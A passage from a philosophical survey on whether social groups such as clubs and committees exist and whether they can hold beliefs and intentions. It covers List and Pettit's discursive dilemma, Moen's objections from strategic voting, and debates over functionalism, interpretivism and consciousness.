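John Horden and Dan López de Sa hold the simplest view, that a group just is its members. Richardson, in *Social Groups Are Concrete Material Particulars*, explains that on this view "the Supreme Court" refers to several people at once, as "Russell and Whitehead" refers to two. Likewise, "the chess club" refers to Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev. Organicists accept that all four exist, so they accept that the chess club exists and deny only that it is a fifth thing.

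Most philosophers have rejected this view because of the two facts about clubs. Pagano explains that some people are the same people as some others only if exactly the same individuals are among them. Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev are not Ana, Ben, Carla and Eva, so if the club is the first four, it cannot become the second four.

Horden and López de Sa reply that "the chess club" refers to different people at different times, much as "the tenants" does. When we say that the club has a new member, we mean that Eva is among the people the phrase refers to now but was not among those it referred to in April. Wilhelm's *Pluralities, Counterparts, and Groups* presents a related theory, on which a group is a plurality at a single time, and what is true of its past or future depends on its *counterparts*, other pluralities that represent it at other times. Both theories can make our sentences about the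 club true, but on neither theory is the club in July the very same thing as the club in April.

The nature club is a harder case, because if a club just is its members, the chess club is the nature club. Horden and López de Sa say that on a chess night "the nature club is meeting" is literally true but misleading, because it suggests that somebody is looking at birds. They add that we sometimes use a group's name to refer to its role instead of its members.

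Richardson also wants to identify groups with their members or with what the members compose, but he finds these replies incomplete. In the sentence "The Supreme Court, which met on Monday, has the power to interpret the Constitution", the power belongs to whatever met on Monday, and a role can't meet. If the same judges also make up a Special Committee on Judicial Ethics, "The Supreme Court has more powers than the Special Committee" still sounds true. But on either identification the Court and the Committee are the same thing, and nothing has more powers than itself.

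Richardson's own explanation is psychological. We seem to see two groups because we expect different things of the same people depending on which social norms we have in mind. If the judges beat some members of Congress at football, it is as natural to say that the Committee won as that the Court won, since neither set of norms concerns football. The example is good evidence that norms produce the impression of two groups, but it does less to explain away the sentence about powers, which seems to be about the law rather than our expectations.

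Other pluralists add something to the list of members. Uzquiano's *Groups* holds that at any time a group is nothing over and above some individuals as they meet a certain condition. A queue, for instance, is some people in a certain spatial arrangement. Uzquiano borrows Fine's theory of embodiment but, as Pagano explains, Uzquiano's conditions are like *being scattered*, which several things can satisfy without becoming one thing. Different people can meet the chess club's condition in April and July, and people who meet the chess club's condition can also meet the nature club's.

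Pagano suggests that a group is a plurality of roles. This accounts for both facts, because Eva can take over Dev's role and the same four people can play two sets of roles. But it fits poorly with Pagano's claim that groups can be found in a corridor, since presumably only the people who play the roles are there.

Pagano also notices that Fine and Uzquiano agree that we have the same group again when the same principle governs who belongs to it and how its members are related. They disagree about whether the group is one thing or many, and Pagano sees no obvious way to decide between them. This helps organicists, because if Uzquiano's theory does everything for clubs that Fine's does, they can accept that clubs exist without believing in any further object.

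### Contessa's crowd

A plural account of clubs is open to nihilists only if they can believe in members such as Ana and Ben. Contessa (2014) argues in *One's a Crowd* that they can. In Contessa's view, there is a cat whenever some simples are arranged cat-wise. "The cat" refers to those simples, and we discovered this much as chemists discovered that "water" refers to H₂O. "The cat" is grammatically singular, but so is "the crowd", which refers to many people. So a nihilist can believe in cats, tables and Ana, as long as each is many things and not one.

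Pierce, who defends views of this kind, adds that nihilists already accept that there are simples arranged cat-wise, and that people came to talk about cats because they encountered such simples. If those simples could be the cats, it seems perverse to insist that cats would have to be something else and then deny that cats exist.

When Contessa announced the paper in a blog post, *New Paper* (2013), a reader objected that a cat can swap old simples for new ones, and that its simples would survive being scattered but the cat would not. Contessa replied to the point about swapping that "this is the same cat as that" does not state an identity and can be true even if some of the simples are different.

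The proposal works better for committees than for tables. Contessa's own model is a crowd, and a committee is much more like a crowd than a table is. We can name the people on a committee, and it is obvious that there are several of them. British speakers even say that the committee *are* divided. A table's parts hold together physically, so lifting one end usually lifts the other. Fine observes that a group's unity is social and comes largely from the members' shared thought that this is *our* association.

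An organicist can also accept the proposal for committees and reject it for tables, and so hold that committees exist but tables do not. This position is odd but consistent, which shows that the argument against tables has little bearing on whether committees exist.

Committees and clubs are harder for the pluralist than tables in one respect, because two clubs can have exactly the same members at the same time, while two tables are never made of exactly the same wood at the same time. Contessa's point about sameness does not solve this problem. If "the chess club" and "the nature club" refer to the same four people, then any relation the chess club has to itself, including being the same club, it also has to the nature club. To distinguish the two clubs, the pluralist still needs something like Uzquiano's conditions or Pagano's roles.

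### Does a club have to be something other than its members?

The main objection to plural accounts is that rejecting composite objects does remove groups, because a club seems to be something other than its members. The club continues when its members change in June, and on any evening of the year the same four people belong to two clubs.

I think this is half right. Every account that takes both facts at face value brings in something besides the members, whether a register, a structure, a condition or some roles, but it need not be an object that has the members as parts. The office of Mayor of London passes from one person to another, and Johnson held it while he also had a seat in parliament. So both puzzles arise even for offices that one person holds at a time, where there aren't several people to compose anything. Hawley uses the comparison to argue that groups can be material objects,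 just as mayors are. The comparison is at least as useful to an organicist, who can treat the chess club as something like an office that four people fill together.

The organicist then has to say whether "the chess club" refers to the office or to the people in it. "The chess club was founded in 1950" seems to be about the office, while "the chess club woke the baby last night" is about the people. But we can also say that the club, which was founded in 1950, woke the baby last night, and we seem to be talking about one thing throughout.

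Fine uses examples like this to argue for his wholes. One is that France has a temperate climate and is a charter member of the United Nations. The land has the climate and the state has the membership, but in his view "France" refers both times to a single whole that includes them both. If such wholes are composite, an organicist cannot accept them and has to paraphrase, perhaps by saying that the people who now fill the office founded in 1950 woke the baby. This paraphrase is clumsy, but no more so than much of what organicists already say about tables.

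### Which groups are left

There may be no single right account. Epstein (2017), in *What are social groups?*, argues that groups are too diverse for one theory to cover them all, and Pagano notes that he and Thomasson take some groups to be one thing and others to be many. In that case, rejecting composite objects might do away with a company and leave a queue. Taken separately, the accounts have these consequences:

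- Nihilism and organicism both remove groups if groups are wholes with people as parts, as Hawley and Hanschmann believe.
- Organicism leaves groups in place if they are sets (Effingham), if they are simply their members (Horden and López de Sa, Wilhelm), if they are members who meet a condition (Uzquiano), or if they are pluralities of roles (Pagano). Nihilism leaves them too, but only if the nihilist can first keep people, for instance in Contessa's way.
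- If groups are realised structures (Ritchie), embodiments (Fine) or wholes that their members constitute (Lasagni), it depends on whether constitution counts as composition. If it does, both views remove groups. If it doesn't, groups can stay, but probably as objects without parts.

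## Are group attitudes needed to explain what groups do?

Someone who accepts that committees exist may still wonder why anyone would credit them with beliefs and desires. List and Pettit have given an influential argument that we need group attitudes to explain what groups do, and Moen has replied to it in several papers. Moen (2021) writes in *Eliminating Group Agency* that both sides think groups are nothing more than individuals organised in a certain structure, so they disagree about whether groups have attitudes, not about whether groups exist.

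### A panel that contradicts itself

Suppose the town council asks a panel of three to advise on a playground with an old climbing frame. The panel has to judge three sentences:

- *p*: The climbing frame is unsafe.
- *If p then q*: If the climbing frame is unsafe, the council should close the playground.
- *q*: The council should close the playground.

The example works best on a reading logicians often use, where an "if" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Ana accepts all three sentences. Ben agrees that the frame is unsafe but thinks a fence around it would be enough, so he rejects the other two. Carla accepts that an unsafe frame would be a reason to close the playground, but she thinks this frame is safe and wants the playground to stay open.

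| | *p* | *If p then q* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority views are inconsistent even though each member's views are consistent. By two votes to one, the panel holds that the frame is unsafe, that the council should close the playground if the frame is unsafe, and that the council should not close the playground. Pettit calls this problem the discursive dilemma. A group that follows its members' votes on every question may contradict itself, so it must sometimes go against their votes to stay consistent.

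### Four conditions that no procedure can meet

Replacing majority voting with some other rule of the same kind does not help. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that when the sentences are logically connected, as these are, no procedure for combining members' opinions can meet all of the following conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the procedure works for every combination of opinions the members might have, provided that each member is consistent and has a view on every sentence.
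- **Collective rationality:** the group's judgements are also consistent and cover every sentence.
- **Anonymity:** every member's opinion counts equally.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgement on a sentence depends only on what the members think of that sentence, and it depends on this in the same way for every sentence.

The playground panel shows why the conditions conflict. Under anonymity and systematicity, the panel must treat any two sentences alike if the same number of members accept them. Three sentences each have the support of exactly two members: "the frame is unsafe", "if the frame is unsafe, the council should close the playground", and "the council should not close the playground". So the panel must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them all is a contradiction, as we have seen, but so is rejecting them all. On the logicians' reading, rejecting the "if" sentence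 means accepting that the frame is unsafe and that the council should not close the playground, and the panel would be rejecting both of those claims as well.

A group therefore has to give up one of the conditions. It could relax collective rationality by requiring more than a simple majority. With three sentences, the group avoids contradiction if it adopts a view only when more than two-thirds of the members share it. Fewer than a third then disagree with any one of the group's views, so at least one member agrees with all of them. Since that member's views are consistent, the group's are too. But in a panel of three this rule requires unanimity, so the playground panel would have no view on anything. List and Pettit reject the rule because groups would too often fail to decide.

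The problem would also disappear if the members could always be ordered along a single spectrum so that, for any given sentence, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. The majority would then always agree with the member in the middle. List and Pettit doubt that even long discussion reliably produces such an ordering. They also reject giving some members more weight than others, because they consider it undemocratic and think it wastes what the other members know. They conclude that groups should give up systematicity and let their judgement on one sentence depend on their judgements on others.

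### Letting the premises decide

Under the *premise-based procedure*, the panel votes on the first two sentences, which are the premises, and then accepts whatever follows from them. Since a majority thinks the frame is unsafe and a majority thinks an unsafe frame is a reason to close the playground, the panel recommends closing it, although two of its three members disagree with that recommendation.

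A *conclusion-based procedure* has the opposite result. The panel votes on whether the council should close the playground, and votes no. To be consistent, the panel must then reject one of the premises, but the procedure does not determine which.

With three premises, a group can even reach a judgement that all its members reject. Moen reports an example from Pettit, which we can adapt to the panel. The panel agrees to hire a contractor if and only if the firm is reliable, affordable and available in June.

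| | Reliable | Affordable | Available in June | Hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Premise-based result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each member thinks the firm fails a different one of the three tests, so the firm passes each test by two votes to one. Under the premise-based procedure, the panel hires a firm that none of its members wants to hire.

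A division of labour can have the same effect. Moen's *Redundant Group Agency* describes an organisation in which one subgroup decides on *p* and another on *if p then q*. In the playground case, engineers might decide whether the frame is unsafe, while lawyers decide whether an unsafe frame would be a reason for closure. The engineers think the frame is unsafe but closure is unnecessary. The lawyers think an unsafe frame would require closure but this one is safe. The council combines the two rulings and closes the playground, although nobody in either subgroup thinks it should.

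### Why List and Pettit credit the panel with a judgement

If a parent asks why the panel recommended closing the playground, we cannot truthfully say that most of its members were in favour. A complete list of the members' opinions would not be enough to explain the recommendation either, because the same opinions would have led to a different recommendation under the conclusion-based procedure. List and Pettit infer that the judgement belongs to the panel itself.

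They think that the members' contributions and the way the group is organised together fix what the group thinks. But in a passage that Spiegel (2026) quotes in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, they point out that, under the premise-based procedure, the members' opinions on the *conclusion* are neither sufficient nor necessary to fix the group's view of it. They call the group autonomous in this sense.

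List and Pettit also rely on a functionalist theory of mind, on which having a mind depends on how a thing works, not what it is made of. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that something is an agent if we can best predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational being with beliefs and desires. Dennett calls this taking the *intentional stance*. In one of his examples, predicting a chess computer's next move from its circuits would be hopeless, but a decent player can often predict it by assuming that the computer knows the rules and wants to win. List and Pettit think that we would similarly miss patterns in what groups do if we looked only at their members.

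Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, explains which groups have such patterns. When strangers on a beach form a human chain to rescue a child from the sea, they act together, but nothing about the group determines what it would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A firm or a club, by contrast, has lasting goals and procedures for pursuing them in new situations, and it can keep both when its personnel change, so we can say how it would act in circumstances that have not arisen.

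A group can also stay consistent without a mechanical rule. Pettit describes a "straw-vote" procedure. Members vote on each question as it comes up and check whether the result fits their earlier votes. If it doesn't, they discuss which vote to give up. The playground panel would notice the contradiction at the third vote and could remove it by changing its position on any of the three sentences. Since the members' original opinions do not determine which position they will change, Pettit says that the group has to make up its mind.

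### Voting against what you believe

All these examples assume that members vote for what they believe, and Moen thinks they often have a reason not to. Suppose Ben knows how the others will vote and cares above all about keeping the playground open. Under the premise-based procedure, an honest vote would help close it, so he says that the frame is safe. To keep his answers consistent, he also accepts the "if" sentence.

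| | *p* | *If p then q* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | No (believes yes) | Yes (believes no) | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | No | Yes | No |

The majority is now consistent, so the procedure has nothing to correct. The playground stays open, as Ben and Carla wanted. The panel also records that the frame is safe, although two of its three members believe it is unsafe.

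Different preferences would lead to a different result. Ben might care most that the panel calls the frame unsafe, while Carla cares most that it treats an unsafe frame as a reason for closure. Under the premise-based procedure, they can vote honestly and both get what they want. Under the conclusion-based procedure, honest votes against closure would force the panel to give up one of the premises, and neither can be sure which. So both have a reason to vote for closure, so that the panel keeps both premises.

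| | Ben and Carla care most about the conclusion | Ben and Carla each care most about a premise |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based procedure | Playground stays open (Ben misreports) | Playground closes (all vote honestly) |
| Conclusion-based procedure | Playground stays open (all vote honestly) | Playground closes (Ben and Carla misreport) |

In each column the result is the same under both procedures. Moen concludes that the members' preferences, not the procedure, determine what the group judges. If so, List and Pettit are wrong to treat the procedure as the working of a group mind, because it is only part of the situation in which the members pursue their own aims.

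This conclusion depends on how much the members know about each other. Carla could also try to save the playground by denying that an unsafe frame is a reason to close it. To stay consistent on the logicians' reading, she would then have to say that the frame is unsafe. But if Ben misreports at the same time, the two swap answers and the panel still closes the playground. This problem doesn't arise in the contractor case, because a member can consistently say that the firm fails every test. In most of his examples, Moen assumes that members know how many others support each sentence.

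Individuals can also control the result without misreporting anything. Moen points out that somebody has to decide what the group will vote on. If Ben chairs the panel, he can ask only whether the council should close the playground, and honest votes will keep it open. If he instead has the panel vote on the premises and derives the conclusion from those votes, honest votes will close it. Even leaving the agenda alone on principle is a decision that affects the outcome. *Collective Agency and Positive Political Theory* gives agenda control and strategic voting as reasons for political theorists to keep explaining legislatures and parties through individuals.

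### A party that denies what its members believe

Strategic voting can also lead a group to adopt a judgement that every member knows to be false. In an example from Moen, three members of a political party vote on whether greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming, whether the party can support cutting them without harming the economy, and whether cuts would leave individual liberty tolerably intact. If all three answers are yes, the party should support cuts.

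All three members believe that emissions cause warming. But one thinks cuts would harm the economy and another thinks cuts would intolerably restrict liberty, so both oppose cuts. If everyone voted honestly, each premise would get at least two votes and the party would support cuts. The two opponents are not sure how the others will vote, so they vote against all three premises. The party therefore denies that emissions cause warming.

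Moen thinks this is a special problem for the intentional stance, which requires us to expect an agent's beliefs to be mostly true. When a person gets something wrong, we can usually point to misleading evidence or information that was hard to get. Here the evidence was plain and every member had accepted it. He argues that to understand what went wrong, we have to stop treating the party as an agent and look at why two of its members misreported their beliefs.

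But people also deny plain facts that they would rather not act on. In Moen's own example, Linda rejects the evidence about emissions because she doesn't want to consume less. He replies that there are no smaller agents inside Linda who misreport their beliefs to her. That is probably true, but we can understand Linda's denial without knowing about her parts, because we know what she wants. We can understand the party's denial in much the same way, since it doesn't want to support cuts. We can learn more about how the denial came about by looking at the party's members, but the denial makes some sense without that.

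### Making honesty worthwhile

A group may be unable to choose a procedure that gives its members no opportunity to gain by lying. The economist Mark Satterthwaite and the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in the 1970s that if there are at least three possible outcomes, any voting procedure that does not make one person a dictator is manipulable. For some combination of preferences, somebody could get a better result by misrepresenting their own. Franz Dietrich and List later proved a similar result for judgements on connected sentences.

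However, a manipulable procedure does no harm if nobody wants to manipulate it. List and Pettit therefore look for ways to make honesty the members' best option, and Moen considers each of them:

- **Fit the procedure to the members' preferences.** If everyone cares most about the conclusion, the group can vote on the conclusion, and if everyone cares most about the premises, it can vote on those. Moen agrees that members would then vote honestly, but says that their preferences would still determine the result. The method also fails if some members care about the premises and others about the conclusion.
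- **Persuade members to care about the premises.** Ben would have no reason to call the frame safe if he cared more about getting the facts right than about keeping the playground open. Moen again objects that the members' preferences would be doing the work.
- **Persuade members to value honesty itself.** List and Pettit suggest a culture in which people approve of honest voting and disapprove of strategic voting. Moen replies that this works only if members know each other's real opinions, want each other's approval, and in fact get it for being honest.

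In the playground case, the last of these conditions might well fail. Ben's lie gives Carla the result she wants, so she has little reason to disapprove. List and Pettit admit it is hard to see how a group could bring about the right preferences.

Moen accepts, though, that if it did, the procedure would determine the group's judgements and we would have to treat the group as an agent to understand it. His argument therefore depends on how people in groups behave, which he infers from their incentives and not from observations of real committees. Incentives to misreport are probably strongest in a small committee whose members know one another's views and care about the outcome. A warehouse clerk who counts stock for a large firm may not know which decisions the count will affect, and has little reason to falsify it. In such a firm, the procedure may matter as much as List and Pettit say.

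Moen may also concede too much. Even if everyone on the playground panel is honest, we can explain its recommendation without mentioning a judgement of the panel's own. Ana and Ben thought the frame unsafe, Ana and Carla accepted the "if" sentence, and all three followed a rule for combining their votes. So an individualist can answer the discursive dilemma without accusing anyone of lying. Ludwig, in *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form*, also resists the dilemma without relying on strategic voting. When it is used to argue against his analysis of sentences about what groups do, he replies that the argument applies only to a simplified version of that analysis.

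According to List and Pettit, the explanation from honest votes doesn't cover what happens after the vote. Once the panel has declared the frame unsafe, a council clerk may expect it to oppose holding a children's party there, even if the clerk has never met the members and two of them have since been replaced. The best argument for group attitudes is that they support predictions like this.

### Are group agents useful fictions?

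*Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* distinguishes three versions of fictionalism about group attitudes. On the first, the group's attitudes are a metaphor for its members' attitudes. On the second, they really belong to whoever speaks for the group, as when Thomas Hobbes treats the voice of the majority as the voice of all. Pettit thinks both versions fail to account for the discursive dilemma. If the playground panel repeated what most of its members think, it would contradict itself, so a group that can act on its judgements must sometimes depart from its members' views.

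The third version treats group agents as *theoretical fictions*. A scholar of international relations may say that one country wants to spend less on defence but believes its rival will not, while thinking that only individuals really want or believe anything. On this view, the group's attitudes are a convenient model, and a sufficiently detailed theory could do without them. As Moen explains, Pettit replies that a group's agency is not fictional if we can reliably explain and predict what the group does by treating it as an agent. A person's beliefs are not fictions just because the person consists of neurons, and Pettit thinks the same is true of a group that consists of people. He accepts that some descriptions in mental terms, such as talk of what the bond market thinks, can be metaphorical.

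Moen objects to the comparison with neurons because group members, unlike neurons, plan how to get their way. He thinks we understand the group better when we take this into account. The objection is good if group autonomy means that the group controls its members' contributions. But Pettit, who responds to Moen only in a footnote, says that the members of a group agent remain ultimately in charge. He uses "autonomy" to mean that their opinions on each question do not separately determine the group's opinion on that question. Ben's power over the panel is compatible with autonomy in this weaker sense, so part of their disagreement is about what the word means.

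*Explaining collective agency* (2025) argues that the attitudes of the members involved should be the main evidence for what a group thinks, so we need not choose between looking at members and treating the group as an agent. Some philosophers instead compare groups to black boxes, whose attitudes we can identify from the outside, as we identify a person's without examining the brain. On the paper's approach, finding out that Ben lied would help us interpret the panel. We might conclude, for example, that the panel does not believe the frame is safe and has only said so. For Moen, by contrast, having to look inside the group is a reason to stop treating it as an agent.

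### Unnecessary or unreal?

Moen uses a principle of parsimony from Dennett to move from the claim that group attitudes are unnecessary to the claim that they are unreal. According to this principle, we should attribute no more intelligence, rationality or consciousness to something than we need to understand its behaviour. If the members' attitudes are enough to explain what a group does, we should attribute no attitudes to the group itself.

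The principle works well against List and Pettit, who accept it and defend group attitudes because of what those attitudes explain. But it does not rule out group attitudes altogether. Moen grants that treating a group as an agent can sometimes help to explain or predict what it does, and claims only that this works less reliably than with individuals. Dennett takes the intentional stance towards chess computers as well as people, so on his view something less predictable than a person may still count as having attitudes. List now treats success in interpreting a group as an agent only as good evidence that it is one, so occasional failure is only evidence that it is not.

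Moen's argument has less force against a reductionist, who thinks that the panel's judgement consists in its members' votes under the agreed procedure. As with the traffic jam and its drivers, if the reductionist is right, explaining the outcome by the votes and procedure alone does not show that there was no judgement. Spiegel, who also rejects group agency, compares it to thermodynamics, which we can in principle replace with a more complex description of individual particles. But this comparison helps the reductionist, since a gas still has a temperature even if we describe it particle by particle.

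Spiegel also asks in her subtitle whether groups really exist, and treats List and Pettit as arguing for an additional entity. List and Pettit encourage this reading when they write "Hence group agents exist". But someone can deny that group agents exist and still believe that groups exist.

In *Against Corporate Responsibility*, Moen (2023) also concludes from strategic voting that members control what their group thinks and are therefore responsible for what it does. This seems right about Ben, who lied to get his way. But Ben lied because he wanted *the panel* to recommend keeping the playground open, which is awkward for anyone who denies that the panel makes judgements. They can say that he only wanted certain words to appear in a report that council staff would follow. The reductionist will reply that a panel makes a judgement by producing such a report under rules that the members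 and the staff accept.

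## Do groups have what it takes to hold attitudes?

A panel can produce a report under agreed rules, but whether that counts as making a judgement depends on what a judgement is. Some groups probably have attitudes if an attitude is any state that has a certain function, but groups probably have none if attitudes also require consciousness or a single body.

### What a firm would need

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of what it does. The belief that it is raining is whatever state responds to signs of rain and, together with a desire to stay dry, makes its owner take an umbrella. Since this description mentions a desire, functionalists define all the attitudes at once, as a network of states that respond to the world, affect each other and produce behaviour.

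Suppose a bakery firm is looking for a town for its next shop. Its sales staff report that Ashby has no decent bakery, and the managers write this into the firm's plan. Because of that entry, the property department rents a shop there. If a rival had opened in Ashby first, somebody would have crossed the entry out. So the firm has a state that responds to evidence and, together with its aim of making money, produces the behaviour we would expect from a belief that Ashby needs a bakery. In *Two theories of group agency*, Strohmaier (2019) thinks that this kind of functionalism extends readily to corporations. He notes, though, that Bryce Huebner, who defends group minds on functionalist grounds, sets a higher standard that only some groups meet.

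Interpretivists rely on Dennett's intentional stance. For them, the bakery has beliefs and desires if an ideal observer who knew everything about its behaviour could reliably predict what it does by taking that stance. Without reading the bakery's plan, the observer notices that it opens shops where there are few bakeries and closes shops that lose money, and predicts that it will open one in Ashby. If such predictions keep succeeding, the bakery has the belief, whatever goes on in its offices.

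List and Pettit call themselves functionalists, but Strohmaier counts them as interpretivists because they hold that a system's performance, not its make-up, determines what it believes. Their functionalism doesn't require any particular internal states.

Interpretivism may imply that too many things have minds. Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body with no brain, whose nerves are controlled by radio from a computer on Mars. It behaves like an ordinary person, so interpretivists seem to have to say that it has beliefs. They may also have to say that humanity intends to warm the planet, since supposing so lets us roughly predict what humanity will do. List and Pettit avoid this result by requiring a fairly high standard of rationality, which humanity doesn't meet because it also closes coal plants. Deborah Tollefsen, another interpretivist, adds that an agent must say things we can interpret.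 The bakery could meet both requirements.

### Two committees with the same members

Strohmaier invented a case in which the two theories give different results. A philosophy department fills each of its committees by drawing five names from an urn, and puts the names back before the next draw. By chance, the teaching committee and the public engagement committee have the same five members. The public engagement committee then sends an unsigned email inviting everyone to the pub. Its members know which committee sent it because they remember the meeting. But interpretivists look at how a group deals with the world outside it, and outwardly the two committees did the same thing, since the same people did it.

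Interpretivists can reply that the committees still differ in what they *would* do. If the head of department asked, the public engagement committee would own up. So Strohmaier changes the case so that each committee can dissolve itself or the other just by intending to. At a joint meeting, a member announces that if a coin lands heads, each committee intends to dissolve itself, and if it lands tails, each intends to dissolve the other. The coin lands heads and both committees cease to exist. They can't answer questions afterwards, and before the toss there was no answer to give. Yet the members know that each committee intended to dissolve itself.

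Functionalists can explain the difference by looking at what happened in the meeting. Strohmaier suggests, as one possibility, that an intention belongs to the teaching committee if it has the right causal connection to that committee's representation of itself. This would depend on how the members thought about what they were deciding.

An interpretivist might deny that there are two committees, as philosophers who identify groups with their members would. Strohmaier answers that the committees are distinct because they have different duties, and that most writers on groups accept that two groups can have the same members. The interpretivist might instead say that there is no fact about which committee intended what, but the members would find that hard to believe.

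It seems better to count the members' discussion as part of the committee's behaviour. Strohmaier objects that interpretivism would then hardly differ from functionalism. That would make interpretivism less distinctive without making it false. Meetings have minutes and witnesses, so an interpretivist also has some reason to treat them differently from events in a person's brain.

The case won't persuade anyone who denies group attitudes, because it assumes that the committees have intentions. Someone who denies this can say that the members know only which sentence one of them spoke and how the coin landed.

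### Does a firm's intention do anything?

In *Against Group Cognitive States*, Rupert asks what a group's attitudes would cause. He considers cognitive states in general, the states that help to produce intelligent behaviour, and leaves consciousness aside because he thinks it would make the case against groups too easy. Suppose we say that Microsoft hired Sally because it intends to develop a new operating system. She receives a letter, an office key and a salary. Each member of a hiring committee voted for her, somebody posted the letter, and somebody else arranged the payments. Rupert argues that once we know what these people thought and did, an intention of Microsoft's own adds nothing to the explanation. Since we also have no independent reason to believe in such an intention, he tentatively concludes that there isn't one.

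The same reasoning might seem to eliminate Sally's beliefs, since her neurons could in principle explain everything she does. Rupert replies that each of us has first-person evidence of having thoughts, even if we are often wrong about which ones. He puts more weight on a second reply, that psychology describes patterns neuroscience can't easily express, because many different physical states can realise the same belief. That is a reason to believe in psychological states as well as neural ones. But an explanation of Microsoft's behaviour through its employees is already psychological, so we have no similar reason to add intentions of Microsoft's own.

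Defenders of group attitudes can say that groups have patterns of their own, but Rupert describes a group pattern that individual behaviour can explain. When animals look for food at two sites, one with eighty per cent of the food and the other with twenty, roughly eighty per cent of them go to the first, as if the group had worked out how to feed efficiently. A single great tit already divides its visits between sites in proportion to the food it finds there, so a hundred of them will spread out in the same way without the flock solving any problem.

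The great tits are an easy example for Rupert, because the flock does on a larger scale what each bird does by itself. The contractor example in the previous section is harder for him, because the panel's decision isn't just the members' decisions added up. But the members' votes and the rule for combining them still explain it.

Rupert also considers whether groups could have attitudes that have no effects of their own. A rock's mass is the sum of its parts' masses, and perhaps it has no effects beyond theirs, but our theory of mass still implies that the rock has mass. A good theory of belief might likewise imply that some groups have beliefs.

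He doubts that groups have what it takes to hold attitudes, because they are so unlike people. When you flip a light switch to warn the police, your action ends in a fairly automatic movement of your arm, whereas a firm's action usually ends in people making their own decisions. Typical groups also lack the mental representations that cognitive scientists describe and anything like short-term memory.

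How damaging this is depends on how detailed a description of belief should be. The bakery's plan fits a rough, common-sense description of what beliefs respond to and what they lead to, but not one taken from cognitive science. One reason to favour the rough description is that people correctly credited each other with beliefs long before anyone studied short-term memory. But Silver, in *Group Action Without Group Minds*, reports that opponents usually find it too undemanding, and say that if groups have mental states in this sense, those states don't deserve to be called mental states.

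### Belief and consciousness

Many of these opponents think groups can't hold attitudes because they lack consciousness. A goalkeeper can believe things, but Overgaard (2019), in *Can groups believe that p?*, denies that his team can unless the team itself is conscious. Most defenders of group beliefs don't want to say that groups are conscious. Tollefsen, for instance, thinks that groups experience things only through their members.

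In *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis*, Overgaard and Salice (2019) argue that groups without consciousness have no beliefs. To believe something, you have to take it to be true, which they call endorsing it. A student who assumes that there is a largest prime number in order to prove that there isn't one doesn't endorse the assumption. They argue that endorsing something includes being disposed to judge consciously that it is true.

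You can believe that Paris is the capital of France while you are asleep, or when you haven't thought about it for years. But they say that if you are awake, your memory is working, and you carefully consider whether Paris is the capital, yet it still doesn't seem true to you, then you don't believe it.

Overgaard and Salice's best example comes from grammar. English speakers can tell that "Many times have I told him" is correct and that "My phone is cheaper than the one have you" is not. Some state in them presumably carries information about when a verb can come before its subject, and this state affects what they say and which sentences they accept. But most speakers would have no opinion about the rule itself. They conclude that this state isn't a belief, although a grammarian to whom the rule seems true does believe it.

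They also argue that behaviour isn't enough for endorsement. A military commander has to move his troops without reliable information, so he assumes the enemy has taken a nearby hill. He may give exactly the orders he would give if he believed it.

A functionalist can reply that we should look at more than the commander's orders. If he is only assuming that the enemy is on the hill, he will probably send a scout when he can spare one, and he won't tell his superiors that he knows where the enemy is. The bakery can similarly distinguish a figure it uses for planning from one it puts in its audited accounts. Overgaard and Salice say that the commander may act for a long time as if he believed, but they don't show that he always would. If he wouldn't, a sufficiently detailed account of what beliefs do might distinguish believing from assuming without mentioning consciousness.

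Overgaard and Salice say that the believer must be the one who is disposed to make the conscious judgement, so the fact that the bakery's managers are conscious doesn't show that the bakery has beliefs. Similarly, if there were little people inside Jack to whom the rules of grammar seemed true, that wouldn't mean that Jack believed the rules.

Margaret Gilbert and Daniel Pilchman propose that groups have their own kind of belief, which need not meet the requirements for individual belief. Overgaard and Salice reply that if a firm's state counts as a belief because of its role in guiding behaviour, a person's state with the same role should count as a belief too. English speakers would then believe grammatical rules they have never considered.

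But the bakery's view of Ashby differs from an English speaker's grasp of grammar in that the managers can announce it, draw conclusions from it and reconsider it. Philosophers call a state *access conscious* if its content is available for reasoning and action, and *phenomenally conscious* if there is something it is like to be in it. *What it might be like to be a group agent* points out that people often speak of corporations as aware of economic conditions, but find it much harder to imagine a corporation having experiences. Perhaps belief requires only access consciousness, which a firm could have.

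Overgaard and Salice reply that having information ready for use is different from consciously thinking of it. Jack's belief that penguins live near the South Pole may be ready for use while he is looking for a beer. If we add a second state that represents this belief, but is itself only ready for use, Jack still isn't thinking about penguins. They suggest that phenomenal consciousness is missing, though they admit that they haven't ruled out every other explanation. Another possible explanation is that Jack isn't using the information. The bakery does use information when it rents a shop because Ashby has no bakery. The two sides disagree about whether it must also experience anything to *believe* that information.

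Even if the argument works, it applies directly only to belief. Overgaard and Salice allow that defenders of group minds might still argue for group desires or intentions, though a mind with desires but no beliefs would be rather limited. Defenders could instead accept that groups are conscious. Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

### Bodies and organisation

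Manuel Velasquez argued in 1983 that an act belongs to whoever originates it by moving a body that they directly control. A firm has no body of its own, so when it pollutes a river, its employees open the valves. Rupert mentions a similar argument in a footnote, that everything we do intentionally comes down to basic actions, which we don't do by doing something else. Groups do everything through the actions of other agents, so on this argument they never act intentionally.

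*Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, a later paper by Velasquez, traces the main argument for treating corporations as separate moral agents to a mistake that derives from the fallacy of division, the assumption that what is true of a whole must be true of its parts. If a firm polluted a river but no single employee did, the employees may have polluted it together, as the protesters surrounded the building together. It doesn't follow that something other than the employees polluted it.

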